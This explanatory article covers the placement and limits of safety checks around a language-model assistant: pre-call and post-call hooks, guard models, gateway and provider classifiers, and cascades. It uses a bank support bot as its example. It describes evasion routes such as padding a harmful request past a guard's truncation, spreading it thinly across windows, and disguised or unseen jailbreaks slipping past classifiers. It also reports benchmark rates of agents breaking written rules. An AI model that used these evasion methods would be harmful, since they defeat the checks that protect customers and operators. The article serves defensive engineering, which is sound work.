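# Checking language model requests and responses at different stages: what each check can see

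## What a hook is and where a model request can be checked

An assistant built on a large language model also includes ordinary software that collects the user's message, sends it to the model and delivers the answer. This software can run safety checks along the way, such as a search for card numbers, a filter for abusive text, or a second model that labels messages as acceptable or not. Developers attach these checks at hooks, which are named points in the handling of a request where the software runs extra code, whatever the model outputs. A hook's stage is the part of the handling at which it runs, such as before the model call or after the response. The stage determines which text already exists for a check to read and which harm the check can still prevent.

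The running example is a bank's support assistant. Customers ask it about their accounts, and it can look up records and issue refunds. A customer may paste a full card number into the chat, which the bank does not want to send to an outside company. The assistant may also reveal another customer's address or issue a refund the bank does not owe.

### One request, from arrival to delivery

A customer writes: "You charged me twice on card 4929 1234 5678 9012, please refund one payment." The bank's application puts that message into a context, which is everything the model will receive for this call: the bank's system instructions, the earlier messages of the conversation, documents retrieved from the bank's records, and definitions of the tools the model may ask the software to use. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar assembly in a framework for personal assistants,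 which also includes material that users typically never see, such as the current time and reminders inserted by code. Much of what the model reads may therefore come from somewhere other than the customer. If the retrieval step fetches the wrong record, another person's address enters the context although nobody typed it.

The application sends the assembled request to a gateway, a server that all requests pass through on their way from applications to model providers. *Custom Guardrail*, a documentation page for the LiteLLM gateway, lists what a check can read there: the messages, any images, the tool definitions, the name of the model, and the user and team associated with the caller's access key. The gateway then forwards the request to the provider, the company that runs the model.

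The model produces its answer one token (often a word or part of a word) at a time. The provider can return the whole answer at once or stream it, sending the text as the model generates it. With streaming, the customer may read the start of an answer before the model has generated the end. The model may also output a request to run the refund tool. The application then typically runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, so one customer message can lead to several model requests.

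For an answer returned whole, the path with its hooks looks roughly like this:

```
request = assemble(instructions, history, documents, tools, message)
request = before_call(request)          # hook: may edit the request, or raise an error
start alongside_call(request)           # hook: may raise an error, cannot edit
answer  = model(request)
answer  = after_call(request, answer)   # hook: may edit the answer, or raise an error
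deliver(answer)
```

### Hooks and instructions

If the bank wrote "never repeat a card number" into the system instructions instead of using hooks, the model would receive that sentence on every call, but nothing would ensure that its output complied. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, classifies each mechanism for steering an agent by what triggers it and what it guarantees. The software always loads a standing instruction file, but the file is only advice. The software also runs a hook every time its event occurs, and the hook can block an action.

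The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delivers a project's instruction file as a user message after the system prompt, so the model receives the rules as more text to read. Anthropic describes these files as context, not enforced configuration. Its *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for anything that must never happen, because the model can break a written rule in a long session, an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection (an instruction planted in material that the model reads). Users can also attack a rule with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse.

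In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), putting the policy into the prompt cut violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases (122 of 300). The rate with the policy in the prompt varied widely between models, at 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The benchmark keeps some facts that the policy depends on out of the model's context, so these figures probably overstate how often a model breaks a rule that it has the information to follow.

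Closer to the bank's situation, *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested three deployed municipal chatbots with questions that involve several rules at once, and judged 44 of 90 responses incorrect. Such questions are harder than the ones users usually ask. Still, seven of the nine models in the paper's main comparison did worst on prerequisites, where a rule makes one thing conditional on another. A bank has many rules of this kind, such as discussing an account only with someone who has passed the identity check.

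Spot checks may miss non-compliance. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that non-compliance among coding agents is concentrated in instructions they essentially never follow, so a developer who finds that an agent follows a few sampled rules has learned little about the rest. The paper also reports that 62.9% of the instructions with observable effects could be turned into automated checks, which suggests that developers could check a large share of written rules automatically instead of relying on the agent to follow them.

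Code does not always beat a prompt. In an experiment on delegated tasks, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) recorded no violations in 384 runs under a "constitutional" prompt, against 27 under a concise one. The constitutional prompt also beat a guard written in code, but the two conditions supplied different policy information, so the result does not isolate the effect of using a prompt instead of code. Zero violations in 384 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, if the runs are independent. The bank can accept that rate for tone of voice, but probably not for refunds. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), prompting makes an unwanted course of action less likely but "does not remove" it. The paper applies the same reasoning to a check that the agent chooses whether to call, since the agent may skip it. A "check the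 refund policy" tool that the bank gives its model is therefore not a hook.

However, a hook is guaranteed to run only if the developer has registered it correctly. LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* warns against naming a class in the configuration where the gateway expects an instance of that class. With this mistake, older versions started normally and served traffic but never ran the hooks, and gave no error or log line. Even when a hook runs, its check may be poor. All hooks in Claude Code fire deterministically, but two of the five types pass the question to a Claude model, and Anthropic recommends these for decisions that require judgement.

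### Guard models and their errors

Pattern matching finds most card numbers, but it can't determine whether a message is a jailbreak. For such questions, operators use a guard model, a separate model trained or prompted to label requests or responses as allowed or not. Guard models, like the models they guard, apply written policies imperfectly. *SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well models apply a policy supplied in their context. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2% on the main score. A dedicated guard model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, scored 23.6% when given the whole policy and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. This is a reason for the bank to use several narrow checks instead of one with a long rulebook, though doing so requires more model calls.

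A check's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Because these rates have different denominators, most flags can be mistaken even when the false positive rate is low, if harm is rare. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 messages in a day, 20 of them harmful, and a guard model has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. The guard model catches 18 of the harmful messages and flags about 100 harmless ones, so more than four in five flags are mistaken.

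### Observing, changing, stopping

A hook determines how a check can act on its verdict. It may let the check read and record the text passing through, change that text, or stop the request or answer altogether. Zhu and colleagues define a hook as a function, registered for a named event, that may inspect the event's data, log it, modify it or block it. *Harness as a Language* (2026) assigns these powers to different points in an operation. Code attached at the start receives the inputs and may modify them, code attached at completion receives the output and may modify it, and code at almost any event may abort the run.

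The bank needs to be able to change a message, stop an action, or just observe, depending on the problem. Blocking every message that contains a card number would turn away customers with honest complaints, so it makes more sense to replace the digits with asterisks and let the request proceed. An unjustified refund has to be stopped before the money moves. Observing a conversation doesn't protect anyone in it, but it lets the bank discover that the retrieval step keeps fetching the wrong records.

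A hook can stop a request by returning an error or by substituting its own response, such as a polite refusal, for the model's. In LiteLLM, a hook that raises an error returns that error to the calling application. If the hook that runs before the call returns a string instead, LiteLLM delivers the string to the user in the format of a normal answer. Google's *Callbacks*, which documents a feature of the company's toolkit for building agents, says that code that runs before the model call can also return a finished response. The toolkit then skips the call and treats the response as if the model had written it.

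Changes can also interfere with each other. If one hook masks card numbers and another counts them for fraud monitoring, the count drops to zero whenever the masking runs first. *Harness as a Language* avoids this by sending each event to all attached code at once and combining their changes afterwards.

### When a check runs and what it reads

The table lists LiteLLM's main hooks for checks. The last row is a convenience method that developers can write once and run before the call, alongside it or after it.

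| Hook | When it runs | Data received | Can modify | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `async_pre_call_hook` | Before the model call | Request | Request | Yes |
| `async_moderation_hook` | Alongside the model call | Request | Nothing | Yes |
| `async_post_call_success_hook` | After the complete answer | Request and response | Response | Yes, unless the answer is streamed |
| `async_post_call_streaming_iterator_hook` | While the answer streams | Response as it arrives, with the request as a further argument | Response | Yes |
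| `apply_guardrail` | Before, alongside or after, as configured | Text of the request or of the response, with the request body | Either, but not reliably when alongside | Yes, with limits on streamed answers |

Edits made alongside the call do not count because the request may already have left.

People easily run together two choices that the table keeps in separate columns: when a check runs, and what data it reads. The stage sets an upper limit on the data, since before the call there is no answer to read. Below that limit the developer chooses. After the call, LiteLLM supplies both the request and the response, and a check may use one or both:

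```
def after_call(request, answer):
    return guard(answer)             # reads the answer alone

def after_call(request, answer):
    return guard(request, answer)    # same moment, more data
```

Sample code in LiteLLM's documentation checks only part of what it receives. Its example of a hook that runs after the call receives the request and the response, but searches only the response for the word "coffee". Its example of `apply_guardrail` receives the full request body, but sends only the extracted text to an outside checking service. A developer who copies either example gets a check that runs after the response and doesn't take the customer's question into account. Suppose the bank's assistant answers with a street address. The same answer, word for word, may be good service if the customer asked which address the bank holds for him, or a leak if he asked where his former wife lives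 now.

A single check can also run at two stages. LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation* shows a configuration that attaches the same moderation service to the request before the model call and to the response after it.

What a check can detect depends on the format of the content it receives as well as the amount. LiteLLM provides the content of a request both as a plain list of texts and as structured messages labeled with their roles. A check that uses only the plain list cannot distinguish the bank's instructions from the customer's words, so it may flag a system instruction that mentions stolen cards as though a customer had written it.

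### Application, gateway or provider

Operators can attach checks in the application, at the gateway or at the model provider. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) observes that where a control is placed determines which actions it can check and what information it can inspect.

The application has the most information about the situation. It can identify the logged-in customer, and Google's toolkit passes the session state to every callback, so a hook there can compare an address in the answer with the address on that customer's record. Coverage is its weakness, because developers attach Google's callbacks to a particular agent and must remember to attach them again when they build a second one. Google recommends its plugins over callbacks for security rules, citing modularity and flexibility.

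A gateway covers every application that sends its traffic through it, which suits a bank with a dozen teams and one policy on card numbers. However, the gateway has less information than the application. The access key on a request may identify the support application but not the person typing, and the gateway never receives messages that the application has trimmed from the history.

The provider receives only what the gateway forwards, so if a hook at the gateway has masked the card number, no check at the provider can find it. Unlike a bank that rents a hosted model, the provider has access to the model's internal numerical states while the model generates an answer.

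*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* also tested rules of the kind companies use to prevent data leaks. The rules caught only 37% to 44% of violations because they reacted almost exclusively to explicit cues in the visible text. A checker with a complete record of the benchmark's simulated world was substantially more precise, though it also missed some violations that human reviewers had marked. Likewise, nothing in the text of a leaked address shows that it belongs to the wrong customer, so a check at the gateway can catch the leak only if the application also sends the details of the logged-in customer.

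## Checking the request before the model answers

A request check runs on the request the application has assembled, either before the model call or alongside it. No answer exists yet, so the check can't catch an error in the answer, such as a wrong address. But it can run early enough to keep a card number from leaving the bank, save the cost of a model call, and stop an agent before it accesses an account.

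### What a request check can read

LiteLLM gives a request check the caller's identity, the message roles, the tool definitions and the model's name, any of which can change how risky the same words are. "Refund £400 to this card" can lead to a payment if the refund tool is attached, but only to text if the request defines no tools. A question about how criminals clone cards is routine from the bank's fraud team and more worrying from a stranger. The model's name matters if the bank also hosts a model on its own servers, because a card number sent there never reaches another company.

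A check that reads only the user's latest message misses most of what the model will read. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The drawback is that a flagged message stays in the conversation, so the classifiers may flag later requests even if the user has moved on to something harmless.

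Long contexts are a problem for small guard models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard model for requests, which Astroware AI trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens. A support conversation with retrieved documents can easily be longer. If the software cuts off the excess, an attacker can push a harmful request past the cut by putting enough harmless filler in front of it. HaloGuard's developers instead divide a long input into overlapping windows, run the guard on each one, and flag the whole input if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, an input of 10,000 tokens takes four runs. These runs add delay, so the developers intend the method mainly for monitoring conversations after the fact.

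More windows also mean more false alarms. At the 4.3% false positive rate the paper reports for its smaller model, four independent windows would flag 16% of harmless inputs. Overlapping windows share text, so the real figure is probably lower. An attacker can still get through by spreading a request so thinly that every window looks harmless.

### Removing a card number before it leaves the bank

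A hook that masks card numbers has to finish before the software sends the request. A simple version looks like this:

```
CARD = re.compile(r"\b(?:\d{4}[ -]?){3}(\d{4})\b")

def before_call(request):
    for message in request["messages"]:
        if isinstance(message["content"], str):
            message["content"] = CARD.sub(r"**** **** **** \1", message["content"])
    return request
```

The customer's complaint then reaches the model as "You charged me twice on card \*\*\*\* \*\*\*\* \*\*\*\* 9012, please refund one payment." The last four digits are usually enough for the assistant to find the right card in the bank's records. The loop goes through every message because the application resends the conversation history with each call. If the hook masked only the newest message, the full number would leave the bank on the customer's next turn.

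This code misses the 15-digit numbers on American Express cards and any number that a customer splits over two messages. If the customer attaches a photo, the content typically arrives as a list of parts instead of a string, and the code skips the whole message, including the typed text. The sample masking hook in LiteLLM's documentation has the same string test, so a developer who copies it should first extend it to handle lists.

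A trained classifier can catch some of what a pattern misses. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found that personal data was the easiest to detect of the problems they tested. A classifier based on word and character frequencies recognized 97.9% of the texts that contained personal data, in about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Such a classifier doesn't show where in the text the data is, so the bank could use it to hold back a message that the pattern missed, but would need another method to find and mask the number.

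A check can fail to mask a number without raising an error. In LiteLLM's `apply_guardrail` method, a check can edit the plain list of texts directly, but it must provide a new list to change the structured messages, because the gateway ignores direct edits to them. A hook that masks the number by editing the structured messages directly therefore appears to work, but the gateway still sends the original digits.

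Developers who use LiteLLM's individual hooks must also implement them for each type of call. Suppose the bank's retrieval step sends the customer's message to an outside embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching. If the mask covers only chat requests, the embedding model would receive the card number.

The order of checks also affects who receives the card number. LiteLLM's sample guard sends the text to an outside checking service. If the bank runs that guard before masking the card number, the outside service receives the number, even if the model provider never does.

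### What to do with a flagged request

A guard model only produces a verdict. HaloGuard returns a safe or unsafe label, the policy category that applies and a confidence score, and the application's rules determine what happens next. The paper lists six possible actions. The table shows how each would work at the bank and how it would affect an honest customer.

| Action | Example at the bank | Effect on an honest customer |
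|---|---|---|
| Allow | A question about card fees | None |
| Block | A prompt that closely matches a known jailbreak | Gets a refusal and must rephrase or call |
| Route to a larger model | A borderline question about how card fraud works | Waits slightly longer |
| Ask for clarification | "Refund it", with three recent payments on the account | Writes one more message |
| Log | A mildly suspicious first message | None |
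| Escalate to a person | A customer who writes that someone is forcing him to transfer money | Waits for an employee |

How a system handles a flagged request can depend on both the request's category and the classifier's confidence. HaloGuard's developers suggest automatically blocking a high-confidence case of cyber abuse, but sending a less certain request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

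HaloGuard's error rates show why blocking every flagged message would be a poor default. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, reportedly misses 9.5% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful cases flagged), is 0.909 out of 1. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them harmful, these rates give about 18 correct flags and 429 mistaken ones. Benchmarks contain many deliberately borderline prompts, so ordinary questions about bank accounts should cause fewer false alarms. Even so, sending a few hundred customers to a slower model is much easier to defend than refusing to answer them.

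HaloGuard's developers argue that it misses fewer harmful prompts than the benchmarks suggest. They reviewed 1,420 of its errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with wrong labels, which would lower the miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. However, they judged the labels against HaloGuard's own policy, so 9.5% is the safer figure to plan with. They attributed only 3% of the false alarms to wrong labels.

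Performance also depends heavily on language. The smaller model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in the Indian languages tested and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian ones. A bank with many customers who write in Hindi or Vietnamese couldn't block requests based on that model's verdicts.

### Flagged requests to Anthropic's models

Model providers run their own request checks. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with safety classifiers that can decline a request: Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Claude Mythos 5 does not include these classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

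When a classifier declines a request, the application receives a successful response with the stop reason `refusal`, not an error. A further field usually names the category:

- cyber harm
- biological harm
- help with developing competing AI models
- attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning
- other areas of the usage policy

If the refusal comes before any output, the response contains no text. An application that displays the model's text would show the customer an empty reply, and error monitoring would not record the refusal. Anthropic therefore advises developers to track refusals separately. It also warns that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the cyber category. A customer's question about what a fake banking app might have done to his phone could conceivably trigger it too.

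Developers can arrange a fallback, in which another Claude model answers the declined request. On the API this is optional, and the version that runs on Anthropic's servers is in beta. With the setting `default`, the servers pick a model based on the category of the refusal. Developers can also name up to three models for the servers to try in order. Some categories, including reasoning extraction, have no recommended fallback, so with the default setting those requests stay declined. Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback, so developers must use their own software to retry its declined requests on another model.

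In Anthropic's apps, by contrast, switching is on by default. A cyber flag on Opus 5 or 5.5 may move the request to Opus 4.8, and a biology flag on Opus 5.5 may move it to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning outright.

This routes requests in the opposite direction from HaloGuard. A larger model may judge a doubtful request better, but a less capable one can do less damage if it answers. The bank might send a confusing complaint to the larger model and a suspicious technical question to the less capable one.

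A customer may still pay for a request that the provider's check refuses. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output if the refusal falls into one of three categories: biology, competing AI models or reasoning extraction. It does this to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale, and it chose those categories because it measures few false positives in them. Every refused request also counts against the customer's rate limit. If the bank's own software blocks a request before sending it, the bank isn't charged and the request doesn't count against its limit.

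Developers need to plan for cases where fallback fails. If the fallback model is overloaded, the application gets the original refusal back. The fallback setting also doesn't apply to model calls that a tool makes while it runs, so the bank would have to configure fallback for those calls separately.

### The limit of judging a request alone

Masking a card number works because the number is already in the request. A request check can only predict harm that arises in the answer. Language models usually draw their answers at random from many possible ones, so the same request can lead to a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next.

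Let x be the request and y the answer that the model draws, with probability p(y | x). Let h(x, y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The probability that the request leads to a harmful answer is then:

```
r(x) = sum over all answers y of p(y | x) * h(x, y)
```

Since the check decides before y exists, the best information it can have about the coming answer is the exact value of r(x).

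Suppose the retrieval step has fetched two addresses from an old joint account, one for the customer and one for his former wife. He asks which address the bank holds for him. The model usually gives the right one, but in 30% of its answers (an invented figure) it gives hers, so r = 0.3.

Of 1,000 such requests, 300 lead to a leak and 700 to a correct answer. If the check allows them all, it misses 300 leaks. If it blocks them all, it turns away 700 customers who would have received their own address. Blocking half of them at random would result in an average of 150 leaks and 350 needless refusals, or 500 errors. Even with a perfect estimate of r, the error rate can't be lower than the smaller of r and 1 − r, which is 30% here.

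The estimate still helps the bank decide which error to risk. If the bank considers a leak ten times as bad as a needless refusal, allowing the 1,000 requests is as bad as 3,000 needless refusals, while blocking them causes only 700. With that weighting, the bank should block whenever r is above 1/11, or about 9%. In this example, it would still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks.

The limit hardly matters for much of the traffic, where r is close to 0, as for a question about opening hours, or close to 1, as for a jailbreak that works reliably. Requests in between are harder to judge, and some of them look harmless until the model has answered. A response check can read y, and experiments that compare the two stages can measure how much this helps.

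A request check can also change x. If the application compares the retrieved records with the logged-in customer and removes the former wife's address, the model can no longer copy it from the context. This reduces the risk of this leak to almost zero without anyone predicting what the model will write.

Developers could also remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next token. In principle, r(x) would then be either 0 or 1 for every request, but the check would have to predict the model's answer without running the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

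### Waiting for the check or running it in parallel

The bank can wait for a check's result before it calls the model, or start both at the same time. Suppose the check takes 0.35 seconds and the model takes 0.6 seconds to produce its first token. If the bank waits for the check, the customer sees the first word after 0.95 seconds, the sum of the two. If it runs them in parallel, the customer waits only for the slower of the two, 0.6 seconds.

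| Check time | First token if the software waits | First token in parallel | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 0.60 s | 0.02 s |
| 0.35 s | 0.95 s | 0.60 s | 0.35 s |
| 0.80 s | 1.40 s | 0.80 s | 0.60 s |

In the last row, the software has to hold back the first part of the answer for 0.2 seconds until the check finishes. Otherwise the customer would read text that the check might still reject.

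Running the check in parallel with the model saves at most the shorter of their two times, so it does little for a fast check. Majhi and colleagues measured six ready-made guard models on a data-center GPU and found average times between 14 and 418 milliseconds. By not waiting for the check, the bank would save about 0.4 seconds per message with the slowest guard model and almost nothing with the fastest.

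A parallel check can reject a request because the software can still discard the model's answer when the check finishes. It can't reliably rewrite the request, because the provider may already have received it, including the card number. The bank must therefore mask the number before the call, even if it runs every other request check in parallel.

Parallel checks also let the model start on requests that the software will then reject. These wasted calls add little expense if few requests are flagged. With 118 flagged messages out of 10,000, the bank would pay for about 1% more calls than it needs.

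Side effects are a more serious concern, because an agent's model may call a tool before the check has finished. OpenAI documents this risk for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. By default, `runInParallel` is set to true, which starts the request check alongside the model and tool calls. The model may therefore have used tokens or run tools by the time the check rejects the request. If the setting is false, the check finishes before the model call.

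A slow guard makes it more likely that the model will act before the check finishes. Suppose the model requests a refund 1.2 seconds after the customer's message arrives, but the guard needs 2 seconds because it writes out its reasoning first. The bank has then paid the refund 0.8 seconds before the software receives the guard's decision to block the request, and stopping the agent at that point doesn't return the money.

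OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting for the check when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and running it in parallel when speed matters more. In its example, a separate agent judges the request, with `runInParallel` set to false. The bank could also let the model start writing immediately but block all tool calls until the verdict arrives. It would then answer questions about fees quickly and still hold refunds until the check finishes.

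Waiting for a check doesn't help if it never runs on the relevant agent, and OpenAI's toolkit runs request checks only for the first agent in a chain. If the bank's first agent sorts incoming messages and hands refund cases to a second one, the second agent's request checks don't run. OpenAI advises developers to put a check next to any tool that has side effects.

### Running a cheap check first

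A cascade is another way to reduce delay and cost. A cheap check reads all requests and passes only the doubtful ones to a more expensive check. Majhi and colleagues built one for jailbreaks, called GuardChain, with three stages:

1. A set of text patterns looks for typical signs of an attack, in less than a millisecond.
2. LightGBM, a classifier made of many small decision trees, scores the request by its word and character frequencies. It runs on an ordinary processor.
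3. Mamba-130M, a neural network with about 130 million parameters, judges the remaining cases on a GPU.

Each stage can block a request, allow it or pass it on. LightGBM gives every request a score between 0 and 1. GuardChain blocks requests that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35, and sends the rest to Mamba.

Majhi and colleagues tested the cascade on prompts from nine public collections. For the familiar prompts, they combined all nine collections and split the prompts at random into training and test sets. For the disguised prompts, they added misspellings, invisible characters and digits in place of letters. For the unseen prompts, they trained on four collections and tested on the other five. The table gives F1 and the average time per request.

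| Test prompts | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | GuardChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.968, 49.4 ms | 0.960, 24.3 ms | 0.911, 32.8 ms |
| Disguised | 0.948, 65.7 ms | 0.927, 24.3 ms | 0.942, 39.0 ms |
| Unseen | 0.412, 49.4 ms | 0.981, 24.3 ms | 0.573, 42.8 ms |

GuardChain doesn't have the best F1 in any row, and Mamba alone is faster in all of them. On familiar prompts, the loss occurs before Mamba runs, because the patterns and LightGBM, which run first, together score only 0.909. Mamba handled 1.9% of those prompts, so it could correct few errors.

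Any cascade can miss unfamiliar attacks if its first stage gives them low scores instead of uncertain ones. On unseen prompts, LightGBM was confidently wrong about 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks (72.2%). It had learned which words were typical of the attacks in its training data, and the new attacks used different ones. Mamba caught 397 additional attacks among the cases that LightGBM passed to it, but the full cascade still missed 1,910, about 60%.

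Passing on more cases helps to some extent. When Majhi and colleagues widened the range of scores that count as uncertain from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65, F1 on unseen prompts rose from 0.478 to 0.573, and the average time increased by less than 4 milliseconds. Attacks that LightGBM scores close to 0 would still get through.

Mamba scored 0.981 on unseen prompts, but a check that flagged everything would score 0.985, because the test set contains 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts. Mamba's published precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. The sample is small, but a bank that used Mamba alone could turn away many customers whose messages differ from Mamba's training data.

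Buying a ready-made guard model doesn't avoid these problems. None of the six that Majhi and colleagues tested matched Mamba on familiar or disguised prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B scored 0 on all three sets. Its 14 categories cover harmful content, but most of the attacks were attempts to override the model's instructions without mentioning anything harmful. The bank should check what a guard model was trained to recognize before comparing scores.

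The main argument for GuardChain is its price. The paper estimates that the cascade costs $3.58 per million requests on unseen prompts, against $6.80 for Mamba alone. At 10,000 messages a day, the bank would save about $12 a year. These estimates include only the milliseconds of computing time that each check uses. Both options need a GPU server, which costs about $8,800 a year at the paper's hourly price if it runs around the clock, even if it is mostly idle. The bank would save a significant amount only if it had enough traffic for the cheap stages to replace some of its GPU servers.

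## Checking the finished response

A response check runs after the model finishes its answer, so it can read the wording instead of predicting it. At the bank, the answer may contain another customer's address, a promise that the refund policy doesn't support, or a request to run the refund tool. The answer also shows whether the model complied with the customer's request or refused.

### What only the answer contains

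The bank can look for leaked addresses with ordinary code:

```
def after_call(request, answer):
    allowed = addresses_of(request.customer) + BRANCH_ADDRESSES
    for address in find_addresses(answer.text):
        if address not in allowed:
            answer.text = answer.text.replace(address, "[address removed]")
    return answer
```

This function removes the former wife's address whether the customer asked for it or the model confused two records, because it doesn't judge the request. The list of branch addresses is there because customers also ask where they can pay in a check. The function still depends on good data. If the customer's record lists his former wife's address from an old joint account, the function won't remove it. If the answer has "14 Mill Rd" and the record has "14 Mill Road", it deletes the customer's own address.

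Some unsupported claims are easy to detect. When the assistant writes that it has refunded £40, the software can look for the payment in the bank's log. A claim about policy is harder to check, because the check has to compare the answer with the documents the assistant retrieved. If the policy allows ten days for a refund and the assistant promises two, a guard model might detect the discrepancy, but only if it receives both texts.

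An answer can also be a tool call. LiteLLM passes the model's requested tool calls to `apply_guardrail` along with the text, and the check can edit the calls or raise an error. At that point, a refund is still just a message containing an amount and an account number, so the bank can stop it before any money is sent.

Bedrock Guardrails, a checking service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, replaces a response that fails a check with a preset message or masks the sensitive parts, according to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. Masking suits a response that contains a leaked address but is otherwise useful.

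### Separate tasks for requests and responses

*Llama Guard* (Inan et al., 2023) argued that the moderation services of the time didn't distinguish between the risk from a user and the risk from an assistant. Users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it, so the two call for different judgments. The guard model that Meta released with the paper, also called Llama Guard, handles both as separate tasks. Its instructions specify whether to assess the user's messages or the assistant's. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the request safe and the response unsafe.

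To train and test the model, Meta's staff gave separate labels to the prompt and the response in 13,997 pairs. They labeled 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses as harmful, so at least 678 harmless prompts must have received harmful responses. On its own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses, where 1 is perfect. (The measure is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.)

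The responses in that dataset came from an internal Llama model that complied with some requests and refused others. The results are very different for models trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Attempt and outcome

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) reports on 1,250 pairs of prompts and responses, labeled for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Annotators at Microsoft wrote the prompts, sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters turned off, and then labeled prompts and responses independently. The table gives the number of pairs of each kind, an equivalent case at the bank, and the verdicts two perfectly accurate checks would return.

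| Request | Response | Example at the bank | Request check | Response check | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | A man asks for his former wife's address and gets it | Flags | Flags | 109 |
| Harmful | Harmless | He asks for her address and the assistant refuses | Flags | Passes | 745 |
| Harmless | Harmful | He asks for his own address and gets hers | Passes | Flags | 32 |
| Harmless | Harmless | He asks for his own address and gets it | Passes | Passes | 364 |

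The two checks give different results for 777 pairs (62%), although neither is wrong. The request check measures what the user attempted and the response check measures what the model produced, so when the model refuses an attack, the request check correctly flags it and the response check correctly passes the refusal.

Of the 32 harmful responses to harmless prompts, annotators rated 29 at the lowest harmful level, three at the middle level and none at the highest. One prompt stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and the model described the injuries it caused. A school might want that answer, so whether it counts as harmful depends on the operator's policy.

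How likely a harmful request is to get a harmful response depends on the model that answers it. Hu and colleagues also gave 600 public prompts to six models and had GPT-5 label the results. Harmful prompts led to harmful responses 7.4% of the time with gpt-oss-120b and 27.0% with Grok 4. A bank that switches models could therefore have the same number of flagged requests but several times as many harmful answers.

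The 1,250 pairs don't measure how common each combination is in real traffic, because the annotators deliberately wrote many harmful prompts. At the bank, harmless requests would far outnumber harmful ones, so the third row of the table can matter more. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 daily messages are harmful. At the rate in the Microsoft data, 109 out of 854, those 20 would produce two or three harmful answers. If 0.1% of the other 9,980 requests (an invented figure) also led to harmful answers, that would add about ten more, and a perfect request check would miss them all.

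### Blocking answers and acting against accounts

The outcome is the better measure for deciding whether a customer should receive an answer. An operator that withheld the response to every harmful prompt in the Microsoft data would have withheld 854 responses, 109 of them harmful, and still delivered the other 32 harmful responses. Some of the withheld responses could have helped. Of the 106 prompts about self-harm, 94 received a response that was harmless in that category, and a person in distress may need that response more than an error message.

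Changes in how developers train models make blocking by request even more wasteful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train models to judge the user's intent and now trains them to produce a safe output. In the paper's example, a user asks for the technical details of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's older model o3 answered an innocent wording in full but refused a more suspicious one. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the details even for the innocent wording, but referred the user to professional standards and offered help with a safer version of the task.

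During this training, the reward for a response is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, so the model learns to give whatever part of an answer is safe. If a request check blocks the question, the user doesn't get even that part.

If a user states a harmful purpose, OpenAI's policy requires a refusal even when the policy would otherwise allow the information. The bank might want the same rule for a man who writes that he is looking for his former wife in order to hurt her. It might refuse to tell him even the opening hours of the branch near her home.

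Decisions about a user's account should usually be based on what the user attempted rather than on what the model answered. Suppose someone sends 50 jailbreaks and the model refuses 49. A response check flags one answer, which looks like an isolated problem, while a request check could record all 50 attempts. But if a bank customer asks for his own address and receives someone else's, he has done nothing wrong, and the bank should record the failure against its own system.

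To count attempts, the bank has to know who made them. If the access key identifies only the support application, the application must add its own ID for each customer.

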